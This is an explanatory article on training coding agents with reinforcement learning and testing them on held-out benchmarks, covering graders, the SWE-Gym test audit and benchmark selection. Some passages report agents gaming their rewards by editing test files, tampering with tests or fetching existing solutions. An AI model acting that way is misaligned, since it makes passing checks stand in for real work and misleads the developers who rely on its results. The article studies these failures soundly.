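# Evaluating coding agents on benchmarks held out from their training environments

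## How coding agents are trained and tested

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on software. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and looks at the results, often for dozens of steps. A program called the harness, or scaffold, gives the model its tools and prompts and runs it in a loop. Many developers now train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts programming tasks, automatic tests check what it produced, and training makes the behaviour that led to passing results more likely. A training environment is a set of these tasks, each with a working copy of some software and a way to check the outcome.

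An agent trained like this usually gets better at its training tasks. It may have become better at programming in general, or it may have learned patterns specific to those tasks, such as how the descriptions are worded, which tools are available, and what the tests usually check. Developers therefore also run the agent on held-out benchmarks, whose tasks and scoring were created separately and not used in training. Both the training collections and the benchmarks consist largely of repository tasks.

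### One task from start to finish

Most repository tasks come from GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. A project's repository stores its files and their history, with each saved state called a commit. Users report bugs or request features in issues. A developer may respond with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge. Careful developers include tests, which are short pieces of code that call the software and check the result.

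OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a clear example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user passed the string `(2*x)/(x-1)` to the function `kernS`, which raised an error because it read the variable `kern` before assigning it a value. The issue report is a few lines long and includes the code that triggers the error.

To turn this into a task, the benchmark's builders install the pre-fix version of SymPy in a container, an isolated software environment that starts in the same state every time. They give the agent the issue and the code, but withhold the developers' own change, called the gold patch, and the tests that came with it.

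The harness determines what a step looks like. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) describes SWE-agent, a widely used harness in which the model writes a short thought and one action at each turn, either a file edit or a shell command. The harness carries out the action and returns the output, and the model then takes its next turn. On the SymPy issue, a sensible agent would search for `kernS`, run the user's example to see the error, find the path on which `kern` never gets a value, fix it, and rerun the example along with the module's existing tests before submitting. Finding the right place to edit is a good part of the job, because the average codebase in the SWE-bench benchmark (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has about 438,000 lines, and the average gold patch touches 33 of them.

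What comes out is a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. The grader applies it to the code and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in. For SymPy the pull request added this one:

`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

Pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass after it, so they catch repairs that break something else. The median SWE-bench task has 51 of these tests. An agent solves a task only if every test in both groups passes.

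The same coding task can be used for testing or training, depending on what the developer does with the pass or fail result. The developer can average the results over many tasks to get a benchmark score (pass@1 if the model gets one attempt per task), or train the model by using each result as a reward of 1 or 0. *Scaling Agentic RL* (2026) describes how Prime Intellect, which rents out infrastructure for training models, put about 198,000 software tasks behind one interface for both evaluation and training. The company's catalogue lists the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified alongside collections made for training, so the developer alone is responsible for keeping the benchmark tasks out of training.

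Grading during training often takes a little less compute than grading in the official evaluation. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent trained by reinforcement learning alone, earned its reward by passing a selected sample of the tests within five minutes, while the official SWE-bench evaluation allows thirty.

### What the reward does

The method behind most of this work, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task. The model tries each task several times, eight in Together AI's case, and the attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ from the tests, which the method converts into an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$. The update then raises the probability of what the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative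 one. It excludes tool outputs, which the model did not write. If two of eight attempts pass, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Some variants, including Together AI's, skip the division by the standard deviation. Because the reward does not distinguish between steps, everything the model wrote in a passing attempt gets the same advantage, including steps that did not help.

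If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. For a task the model solves with probability $q$, the chance of this is $q^8 + (1-q)^8$. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate it as 43% for a task with a one-in-ten success rate and 66% for one in twenty, so hard tasks use computing time but often produce no signal. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe first tried on mathematics problems, discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen instead gave partial credit. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, but a single broken pass-to-pass test sets the reward to zero. With either method, the model learns only from tasks on which its attempts score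 differently, and the grader alone determines which attempts count as better.

### Wrong verdicts

A grader decides whether an attempt succeeded. For the SymPy task, it is the line of code above plus the older tests. For other tasks, it may be a script that inspects the files the agent left behind, a rubric, or a human reviewer. People who build task collections commonly check the grader with the gold patch. The tests must pass with the SymPy developers' fix in place and fail with no edit. This shows that the grader accepts one correct solution, but it may still reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones.

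A false negative is a correct solution that the grader rejects. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for use in testing. The issue says that moto raises no error when a user removes a permission that does not exist, whereas the real service raises `ResourceNotFoundException`. Adding the exception does what the issue asks, but the hidden test also requires the exact message "No policy is associated with the given resource.", which appears nowhere in the issue. A model with 9 billion parameters failed all eight attempts at this task. After the researchers added a sentence to the issue giving the message, the model passed seven of eight, so nearly all of the apparent difficulty came from having to guess the message.

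A false positive is a wrong solution that the grader accepts. In a task from pandas, a library for data analysis, the same model wrote a patch that ignored an argument, `into=`, that the old code had handled. The patch passed every test because none of them used that argument. Zhang and colleagues exposed the fault with a short script that gives the same output on the old code and the developers' fix but a different output on the model's patch. Agents can also produce false positives by exploiting the grader. Prime Intellect reports that this happened in its own training runs, where the grading machinery was in the same container as the agent. An agent might, for example, be able to edit a test file.

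Benchmarks and training collections have the same faults because they get their tests from the same place. A false negative, where a test rejects a correct fix, makes a benchmark score too low, but in training it can teach the model the wrong thing. Another pandas task asks for a warning that a certain input format is going away. The issue does not say how to word the warning, yet the hidden test requires the developers' exact text. Zhang and colleagues examined one group of eight attempts at this task, all of which added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and earned the reward, while four others failed only on the wording. The update therefore favoured reciting that sentence, which the model most likely learned from the pandas source code earlier in its training. The audit found a test that rejects correct fixes in 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks it judged.

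### From SWE-bench to training collections

The format goes back to SWE-bench. Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and dropped every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The best model of the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them, working without tools from files that a search program had picked out. The release also included 19,000 training examples from other projects, but without runnable environments, so a model could only imitate the developers' patches. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen the test tasks for unclear issues and unfair tests, and the resulting 500, SWE-bench Verified, became the number that everybody quoted. (In February 2026 OpenAI stopped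 reporting it, on the grounds that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training.)

Researchers lacked training tasks that a computer could run. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) produced them by applying SWE-bench's scripts to other projects, with about 200 hours of manual installation work. Stronger models attempted the tasks, the tests identified 491 successful attempts, and a 32-billion-parameter model learned to imitate those, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. This main result did not yet rely on reinforcement learning.

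Few pull requests have both a good issue and good tests, so *R2E-Gym* and *SWE-smith* create tasks without relying on them. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from ordinary commits, has a language model write the issues afterwards, and generates tests where a commit has none. *SWE-smith* instead inserts bugs into a working project, mostly with a language model or mechanical edits, and keeps those that make an existing test fail. Its full set of 50,000 tasks cost $1,360.

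| Collection | Built by | Source of the task | Author of the issue text | Tasks | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (test) | Jimenez and colleagues | merged pull requests | users | 2,294 | 12 |
| SWE-Gym (training) | Pan and colleagues | merged pull requests | users | 2,438 | 11 |
| R2E-Gym subset (training) | Jain and colleagues | commits | language model | 4,578 | 10 |
| SWE-smith (training) | Yang and colleagues | inserted bugs | language model | 50,137 | 128 |

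By July 2025, Together AI had trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks using only a 1-or-0 reward, raising its score on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42%.

All three training collections exclude the 12 SWE-bench projects or offer a version that does (R2E-Gym had 8,135 tasks before that exclusion), so the agent does not train on the projects used to test it. Nearly everything else about the training and test tasks is the same. Both use Python code, a GitHub-style bug report, a patch as the answer, and the same two groups of tests, and they often share a harness. A gain on SWE-bench Verified after such training is evidence that the agent has improved on unfamiliar projects, but much weaker evidence that it has improved on unfamiliar kinds of work.

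### Four scores

A developer who reports that training worked may be quoting any of four numbers, and people use the phrase "held-out" for three of them.

Training reward is the average reward on the training tasks during training. It depends on the tasks and the grader's mistakes as much as on the model, so switching to easier tasks raises it.

An in-distribution holdout consists of tasks set aside from the training collection. A better score on it means that the model did more than memorise individual tasks, but the holdout has the same tools, format and grader as the training set. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) set aside 40 of their 403 office-work tasks and treat the result as a "pipeline check", a sign that the training had some effect in its own environment. Their model's score rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on the holdout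 and from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench that tests a different kind of work from the training tasks.

A development-set score comes from tasks on which the developer repeatedly tests a model to make decisions, such as when to stop training. Zhang and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for this. They tested the model every ten training steps and kept the highest-scoring of eight saved versions. The model never trained on these tasks, but the highest of eight noisy scores still tends to be too high.

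A held-out benchmark score comes from tasks and a grader that were not used to train the model or to select which version of it to report. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-Bench Pro and 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that were not in their development set. In their three runs on the original SWE-Gym tasks, the measured gain from training depended heavily on the test tasks. The selected versions averaged 52.7% on the development set, up from 46.8% before training. They averaged 60.2% on the 397 tasks, up from 57.2%, and 53.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, down from 53.8%. Selection explains part of the difference between the gains on the development set and the 397 tasks. Another part may be that the development set deliberately over-represents tasks that the untrained model solves about half the time, where scores have the most room to change.

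## Why success in the training environment is not enough

Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the original SWE-Gym tasks, and it gained more on their development set than on either held-out benchmark. A developer who saw only the development set results would have called the training a clear success. Gaps like this are expected because of what the reward measures and what a holdout shares with the training tasks.

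### What the reward measures

Training makes the model more likely to do whatever the grader accepts. Suppose that a share $c$ of the model's attempts are correct, that the grader accepts a share $a$ of the correct attempts, and that it also accepts a share $b$ of the wrong ones. The average reward is then

$$r = c\,a + (1-c)\,b.$$

Only $c$ measures skill. With $c = 0.5$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, the average reward is 0.50. If the model learns to guess which unstated details the hidden tests require, $a$ might rise to 0.9. If it also learns which mistakes the tests don't catch, $b$ might rise to 0.3. The average reward would then be 0.60, even though the model solves the same number of tasks as before.

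Real graders do reward things other than skill. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that one of the team's models fetched an existing solution in 4.3% of its attempts at training tasks. Of those attempts, 72% passed, compared with about 60% of all attempts. This is only a correlation, but GRPO acts on such differences between attempts, and it has no information about where a patch came from. When the model tampered with the tests, it passed only 47% of the time, in an environment that the team had already hardened against some shortcuts. So the environment determines which tricks earn reward, and a model may learn tricks that work nowhere else.

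A model can also come to depend on the harness it was trained in. Models sometimes write a tool call in a broken format, and many harnesses repair the call or reply with a hint. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the attempt goes on to pass, the broken call gets the same credit as everything else in it. The model can then come to depend on the repair, and a stricter harness would refuse the call. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes other ways a model can fit itself to a single harness. It may depend on the order in which the harness presents earlier steps, or on the harness's cues for when to reflect and when to stop, and then plan badly without them.

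### What a holdout shares with the training tasks

An in-distribution holdout exposes a model that has memorised individual tasks. But as Surge AI, a company that builds training environments, points out, a model that has specialised in the tools, grader and task templates can still score well, because the holdout shares them. The holdout changes the tasks but leaves the conditions that determine $a$ and $b$ in the formula nearly the same. If the model has learned what these tests tend to check, its holdout score rises along with its reward. A larger holdout makes the score more precise, but still doesn't show whether the model has improved at coding in general or only in this environment.

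The general argument predates coding agents. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues repeatedly trained models for medical imaging, language processing and other uses, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed. Models that scored equally well on a holdout from the training data behaved very differently once the conditions changed. The researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models that score equally well on such a holdout. A developer who looks only at those scores can't tell which model has the intended skill.

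For coding agents, the harness is the easiest of the shared features to vary. In *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models on recorded attempts from one harness and tested them in others. More training kept raising scores within the same harness, but models did not transfer strongly between harnesses. Training on recordings from OpenHands, a harness specialised for software engineering, helped little in SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent recordings worked moderately well in OpenHands. Because the models learned by imitating recorded attempts, these results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning.

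*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on attempts from four harnesses. The versions normalised rewards differently, and both were tested on SWE-bench Verified. Under the four training harnesses, they scored 0.48 and 0.77 points above their starting point. Under a minimal harness left out of training, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points. These effects are too small and uncertain to show that anything failed to transfer. The design is still the right one, because it changes the harness while keeping the test tasks the same, which separates the effect of familiarity with the harness from other effects.

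In a related experiment, *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) keeps the model fixed and uses an automatic search to rewrite the harness. It reports that gains on the tasks used for the search often came from overfitting, and that in four settings the rewritten harness did worse than the original on the test set. Choosing between versions on separate validation tasks, the usual safeguard, did not prevent this. On SWE-bench, the improvement was clearer and did carry over.

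Gains in training can be real, but it takes outside benchmarks to find out. Mehta and colleagues trained a model on 1,700 coding tasks and saw it improve on all six outside benchmarks they tried. Both the tasks and the grader have to be independent of the training. New tasks expose a model that has memorised old ones, but if their tests come from the same projects and collection scripts as the training tasks, the habits that raised $a$ and $b$ will still raise the model's score.

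### How often SWE-Gym rewards the wrong thing

Zhang and colleagues tested part of this argument by measuring how often the tests in SWE-Gym reject correct work, then training models with and without the faulty tasks.

Of the collection's 2,438 tasks, 2,265 were usable and distinct, and 2,001 reached the stage where the researchers judged the tests. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every assertion (a single check inside a test) in the fail-to-pass tests and flagged those that a correct fix might fail. The two models had no information about how often any model had solved the task. For each flagged assertion, they wrote a patch that did what the issue described but differed from the gold patch in the flagged detail, then ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty if its tests rejected a patch that the model had written and considered a reasonable reading of the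 issue. When the two models' ratings disagreed, each also reviewed the other's patch.

By this standard, 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejected correct fixes. About half of the verdicts involved behaviour that the issue did not ask for. Others involved exact strings, unspecified interfaces or arbitrary design choices.

The 55% may be a little high. Both language models upheld the verdict on 963 tasks, which is 48%. Two of the researchers also labelled 45 flagged assertions without knowing the verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that neither the issue nor the code established what the test required. The repairs give more direct support. Where a sentence or two could supply the missing requirement, the researchers added it to the issue. The untrained model then passed an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight on these tasks. On unchanged tasks that the researchers measured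 again, the average did not change. They released the 1,087 tasks that remained after the audit, including 184 repaired ones, as SWE-Gym-Verified.

The faults are more common in tasks that look hard. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those the untrained model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The Qwen Team also found many more low-quality tasks among those its model never solved. Developers often discard never-solved tasks to save computing time, which might also remove most of the bad tests.

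Filtering tasks by pass rate removes the faulty tasks that do the least damage. A task that the model never solves rarely gives GRPO a group with mixed results to learn from. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, never-solved faulty tasks supplied 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of the groups the model learned from. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied 19.5% of the groups it learned from, and a pass-rate filter keeps all of these tasks.

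The pandas task with the undisclosed warning text is one of these. The required message ends "To read from a literal string, wrap it in a 'StringIO' object", and only two of the eight attempts matched it. The training recipe did not divide by the standard deviation, so those two got an advantage of +0.75 and the other six got −0.25. The four that failed only on the wording got the same −0.25 as the two with other failures.

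Since every attempt had added a warning, the update could teach the model little except to recall sentences from pandas. That habit might well raise the model's score on other, held-out pandas tasks, whose tests come from the same developers, but it would be useless to someone who needs a new warning in a private codebase.

Another task, from moto, rewarded doing more than the issue requested. The issue asks for one function to return its results in pages, but the hidden tests require the same of a second function that the issue never mentions. Of 40 training attempts across two runs, 30 failed only the test of the second function. Only one attempt changed that function, and it was the only one rewarded.

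### Training on better tests

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on different sets of 512 tasks. The original set was a sample of SWE-Gym tasks with their issues and tests unchanged. The filtered set replaced the 77 never-solved tasks in that sample with tasks the model sometimes solved. The audited set came from SWE-Gym-Verified. It had nearly the same mix of difficulties as the original set and shared 314 tasks with it. The researchers used three random seeds for each set, and each run made 80 updates, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per update.

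The evaluation used 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from the second version of SWE-Bench Pro. Neither benchmark shares a repository with the training tasks. The SWE-bench Verified runs used the training harness, while the SWE-Bench Pro runs also changed the harness, the programming languages and the step limit.

| Training set | Untrained model's pass rate on the set | Average reward in training | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro |
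|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 48.3 | 52.1 | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Filtered by pass rate | 56.8 | 60.6 | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 49.8 | 57.8 | 62.6 | 56.2 |

(All figures are percentages, and those for trained models are means over three seeds.)

The filtered set beat the original set by 8.5 points on training reward, but its tasks were easier, and the untrained model's pass rate was already 8.5 points higher on them. A developer choosing by training reward would have picked the filtered set, yet on the held-out benchmarks it did only 1.1 points better than the original on SWE-bench Verified and 2.1 points worse on SWE-Bench Pro. The filtered set also produced the most groups with mixed results, 70.8% against 65.9% for the audited set. This extra training signal did not help, because a fifth of the mixed groups came from tasks whose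 tests reject correct fixes.

Training on the audited set led to higher scores than training on the original set, by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro. On the 314 tasks the two sets share, however, the training rewards were 68.0% and 66.0%, a difference within the variation between seeds.

Another set kept the audited tasks but added 493 tests that catch wrong patches, spread over 143 tasks. Reward on those tasks dropped by about 13 points, mostly because the grader was stricter. When the researchers regraded patches from the earlier audited runs, which had never involved the new tests, the reward fell by about as much. A developer watching only the training curve might wrongly conclude that the model had become worse. Held-out scores did not change detectably.

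In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) obtained a similar result with much smaller models and short Python exercises. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 exercises with rewards from either the original tests, about three per exercise, or about a hundred generated ones. The original tests accepted more wrong programs and inflated the reward by 8.37 points. On held-out exercises, both scored with the larger test suite, the two models ended 0.20 points apart. An inflated reward therefore need not mean a worse model, but the developer could not have learned this from the reward alone.

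Some work on unreliable graders is more optimistic. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on test results with deliberately added errors. In its controlled experiments, though, the errors were redrawn each time a task came up, so they could average out over training. A badly written test accepts the same wrong program, or rejects the same correct one, every time.

Other groups have also improved held-out scores by cleaning up training tasks, though it is harder to tell how much the tests themselves contributed. Liu and colleagues found that for nearly a third of 17,861 candidate tasks, a plausible wrong patch could earn the full reward. Strengthening such tests raised held-out scores even though the model appeared to master fewer of its training tasks. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, detected no gain from their hardened set. Liu and colleagues strengthened far more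 tasks but compared single runs, so the conflict is unresolved. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a quality problem in more than 60% of a collection of command-line tasks. Models trained on a filtered set of under 30% of the collection gained more on two held-out benchmarks than models trained on the unfiltered tasks. The training recipe also changed the reward, for example by penalising repetitive loops, so the larger gain cannot be attributed to filtering alone.

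### How far the SWE-Gym result reaches

The differences Zhang and colleagues report are small. On each benchmark, some runs trained on the original tasks beat some trained on the audited ones. Averaged over both benchmarks, however, every audited run beat every original run, with gains of 2.8 to 5.1 points compared with 0.4 to 2.3. The comparison between the filtered and original sets is less certain. One filtered run fell 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-Bench Pro, and without that run the filtered set would have gained more than the original on average. It is therefore safer to conclude that filtering showed no reliable benefit than that it did harm.

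The study covers one model, one training harness, one training method and one source of tasks. The audit removed some tasks, repaired others and added replacements, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes. The held-out benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so they could not show whether the hardened tests had taught the model to write fewer wrong patches.

A more important gap for the argument about holdouts is that Zhang and colleagues did not set aside any SWE-Gym tasks as a holdout. Their results show directly that training reward can mislead, but we can only infer that a SWE-Gym holdout would mislead too. The inference is fairly safe, because a random sample of the collection would contain about the same proportion of faulty tests.

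### What the holdout is still good for

An in-distribution holdout cannot separate skill from specialisation, but it can show that a model learned something in training. Suppose a model trains for a week and its score on SWE-Bench Pro does not change. It may have learned things that do not carry over to that benchmark, or a fault in the training code may have kept it from learning anything. A gain on the holdout rules out the second explanation. Surge AI uses its holdout to check its training pipeline in this way and relies on outside benchmarks to judge its models' gains on office tasks.

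Such faults are common enough to be worth testing for. The KwaiKAT Team spent a long time adjusting its learning algorithm because rewards were rising slowly and training runs kept crashing. It eventually found that about 16% of early attempts contained a failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works. Some of these failures gave the model the wrong reward. After the team made repairs that brought the error rate below 2%, crashes became about ten times rarer.

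A holdout also helps detect memorisation. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to write programs with machine-checked proofs, going through its training tasks about 13 times. Its reward on the holdout rose sharply at first, which showed that it was learning something general. Later it kept improving on its training tasks but stopped improving on the holdout. A developer who sees this can stop the run early, before running an outside evaluation.

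Reward on the training tasks can still help check whether the training setup works. Liu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 160 tasks, each of which it had solved at least once in four tries, so a sound setup should teach it to solve them reliably. With two public setups, reward rose to about 70% and then training became unstable. After fixes to the reward rules and to the software that generates the attempts, the model averaged 95.8% late in training. Liu and colleagues used the fixed setup for their full training runs and judged the results on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

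## Choosing benchmarks that are independent of the training

A holdout from the training collection can confirm that the training had an effect, but to find out whether the agent got better at programming, the developer needs tasks from outside that collection. What counts as outside depends on the agent's training data, so choosing a benchmark starts with examining that data. For example, a command-line benchmark is new work for an agent trained only to fix Python bugs, but it may be little more than another holdout for an agent trained on thousands of command-line tasks.

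### Nine ways a benchmark can differ from the training data

Task instances are the individual problems. An in-distribution holdout differs from the training set in this respect only.

Overlap in repositories, the projects that tasks come from, matters most when a few projects dominate a benchmark. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists 850 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks under Django, a framework for building websites. An agent trained on Django code from any collection could therefore have an advantage on more than a third of the benchmark.

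Task type is the kind of work, such as fixing a reported bug, configuring a server or writing a program from scratch. Programming language is easier than task type to vary on its own. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes SWE-bench Multilingual as 300 manually curated tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages, including C, Java and Rust but not Python. The benchmark runs on the standard SWE-bench infrastructure, so a developer can change the language while keeping the task type and grading style nearly the same.

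A benchmark's authors are the people who selected its tasks, wrote its instructions and built its tests. Companies that sell training environments also publish benchmarks. Desai, the lead author of the SWE-Marathon benchmark, works at Abundant AI, which builds reinforcement learning environments for AI labs. A lab that buys from Abundant AI should ask whether the same people wrote the benchmark and the training tasks it bought, though Desai's affiliation is not evidence of a leak. In Terminal-Bench-Science, working scientists set the 70 research tasks, rather than model developers or data vendors.

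The grader is independent if it checks solutions differently from the grader used in training. For an agent trained on projects' own tests, newly written checks of what the program does would be independent.

The harness is the one dimension a developer can change without changing the tasks, and it can affect scores a lot. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, GPT-5.4-nano solved 37.4% of the tasks with Terminus-2, a plain command-line harness, and 52.1% with OpenAI's own Codex.

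Task length ranges from minutes to days. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 50 minutes per task, while Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks with a budget of 20 hours each. Long tasks can also differ in structure. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the agent gets a series of large requests and carries out each one on top of the code it wrote for the previous one. If an agent's training attempts all ended at the first passing patch, it has never had to build on its own earlier work.

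The last dimension is whether a benchmark's solutions became public before or after the last date on which anybody collected data for the model, including the text for its original pre-training. The benchmark's own publication date can be misleading. Dan and colleagues published their set in October 2026, but the fixes in it were public before the models they tested existed, so those models may have memorised some of them.

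### From the training data to three benchmarks

The developer first writes down what the data looked like on each of the nine dimensions at every stage of training. This includes the recorded attempts that the model imitated and the tasks used to choose between saved versions. For pre-training, a cut-off date is often all there is to record, and it is safest to assume that the model was trained on any public code older than that.

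The next step is to choose three benchmarks at increasing distance from the training environments. The near benchmark uses different task instances and repositories but keeps everything else as similar as possible. The middle one also changes one or two other dimensions. The far one changes most dimensions and ideally resembles the work the agent is meant to do.

Suppose a developer has an open-weight model whose pre-training data ends in December 2025. The developer trains it on 6,000 Python bug fixes merged before April 2026 in 500 GitHub projects. The projects' own tests determine the reward, the harness is SWE-agent, and each attempt can last up to 40 minutes. The three benchmarks could be recent tasks from SWE-rebench, which keeps adding new GitHub issues; SWE-bench Multilingual; and Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks.

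| Dimension | Training data | Near: recent SWE-rebench tasks | Middle: SWE-bench Multilingual | Far: Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instances | 6,000 fixes | new | new | new |
| Repositories | 500 projects | new, after removing overlaps | new, after removing overlaps | purpose-built workspaces |
| Task type | bug fixes | same | mostly the same | technical work in several domains |
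| Language | Python | same | nine others | many |
| Authorship | users' issues, developer's own scripts | users' issues, another team's scripts | users' issues, curated by hand | a community of contributors |
| Grader | projects' tests | same kind | same kind | separate checks for each task |
| Harness | SWE-agent | same | same | Terminus 2 |
| Length | up to 40 minutes | same | same | up to 8 hours |
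| Release date | before April 2026 | April 2026 or later | 2025 or earlier | 2026, drafted in public |

If the agent improves on SWE-rebench but not on SWE-bench Multilingual, the programming language is the most likely cause, because little else differs between the two. If it improves on both but not on Terminal-Bench, too many differences could explain the result. Rerunning the SWE-rebench tasks in Terminus 2 tests the effect of the harness alone. To test the other differences, the developer needs an intermediate benchmark, such as one with repository tasks but new authors and a new kind of grader. If the holdout score rose but the SWE-rebench score did not, the agent has probably learned something specific to the projects it trained on or to the scripts that collected them.

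The table also shows that a benchmark can be far from the training data in one respect and close in another. SWE-bench Multilingual is further from the training data than SWE-rebench in programming language, but its tasks are old enough that the base model may have seen their solutions. A gain on it after training is still informative if the model had the same exposure before training, but the absolute score is less informative.

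Before choosing a benchmark, the developer should run the untrained model on a sample of it. If the model solves nearly everything or nearly nothing, the benchmark can't show a difference after training. The strongest agents solve almost all of Dan and colleagues' set, but Zhang and colleagues' much smaller model solved about half of it before training, which is close to ideal. Terminal-Bench 4.0 could be too hard for the invented agent. On version 3.0, Terminal-Bench reports 5.1% for GLM 5.2 and about 34% for the best models. If version 4.0 is too hard, an older version might be the better far benchmark.

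### How the main kinds of benchmark are built

SWE-bench Verified is the standard example of a fixed public set. Anyone can inspect its 500 tasks, run them and compare the result with years of published scores. Its weakness is that anyone training a model can find the tasks too. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed a score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

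Regularly refreshed benchmarks make it possible to test a model on issues newer than its training data. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live keep adding new issues. According to *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), they use software agents to collect the issues and set up the environments, which people did largely by hand for SWE-bench. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) used SWE-rebench for both training and testing. From 21,336 tasks in about 3,400 Python repositories, they selected 7,249 to train a 72-billion-parameter model, then tested it on held-out tasks from May and June. Its score rose from 14.5% to 35.0% on the May tasks and from 14.6% to 31.7% on the June tasks. The later dates guard against memorised solutions, but the same pipeline produced the training and test tasks, so this is a near benchmark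 for their agent, with the same language, issue format and kind of grader.

SWE-Bench Pro adds private parts. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, took pairs of consecutive commits that together resolve an issue, dropped trivial edits, and had people write a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task. The average reference solution changes 107 lines across 4.1 files. They divided the 1,865 tasks by repository:

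- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other projects, chosen to mirror the public set. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, keeps it private to test for overfitting later.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 codebases that Scale AI bought from startups. It publishes scores on these tasks but not the code.

All the open-source projects have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code, but a developer who ignores the licences or interprets the law differently can still do so. The parts of the benchmark that are kept private are better protected.

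In 2025 the best models solved over 40% of the public tasks but under 20% of the commercial ones. GPT-5, for example, scored 41.8% and 15.7%. Memorisation of public code, harder company codebases and differences in run settings may all contribute to this gap. Comparing the public set with the held-out set would be a better test of memorisation, because their tasks are similar and differ mainly in whether they are public.

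Dan and colleagues have since removed 89 tasks from the public set and repaired 391 others, mostly because of faults in the instructions or the grading. They released the remaining 642 tasks as version 2, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them. The tested systems score between 52.9% and 98.0% on a Hard split of 51 tasks, which the team chose partly because several families of models had failed on them.

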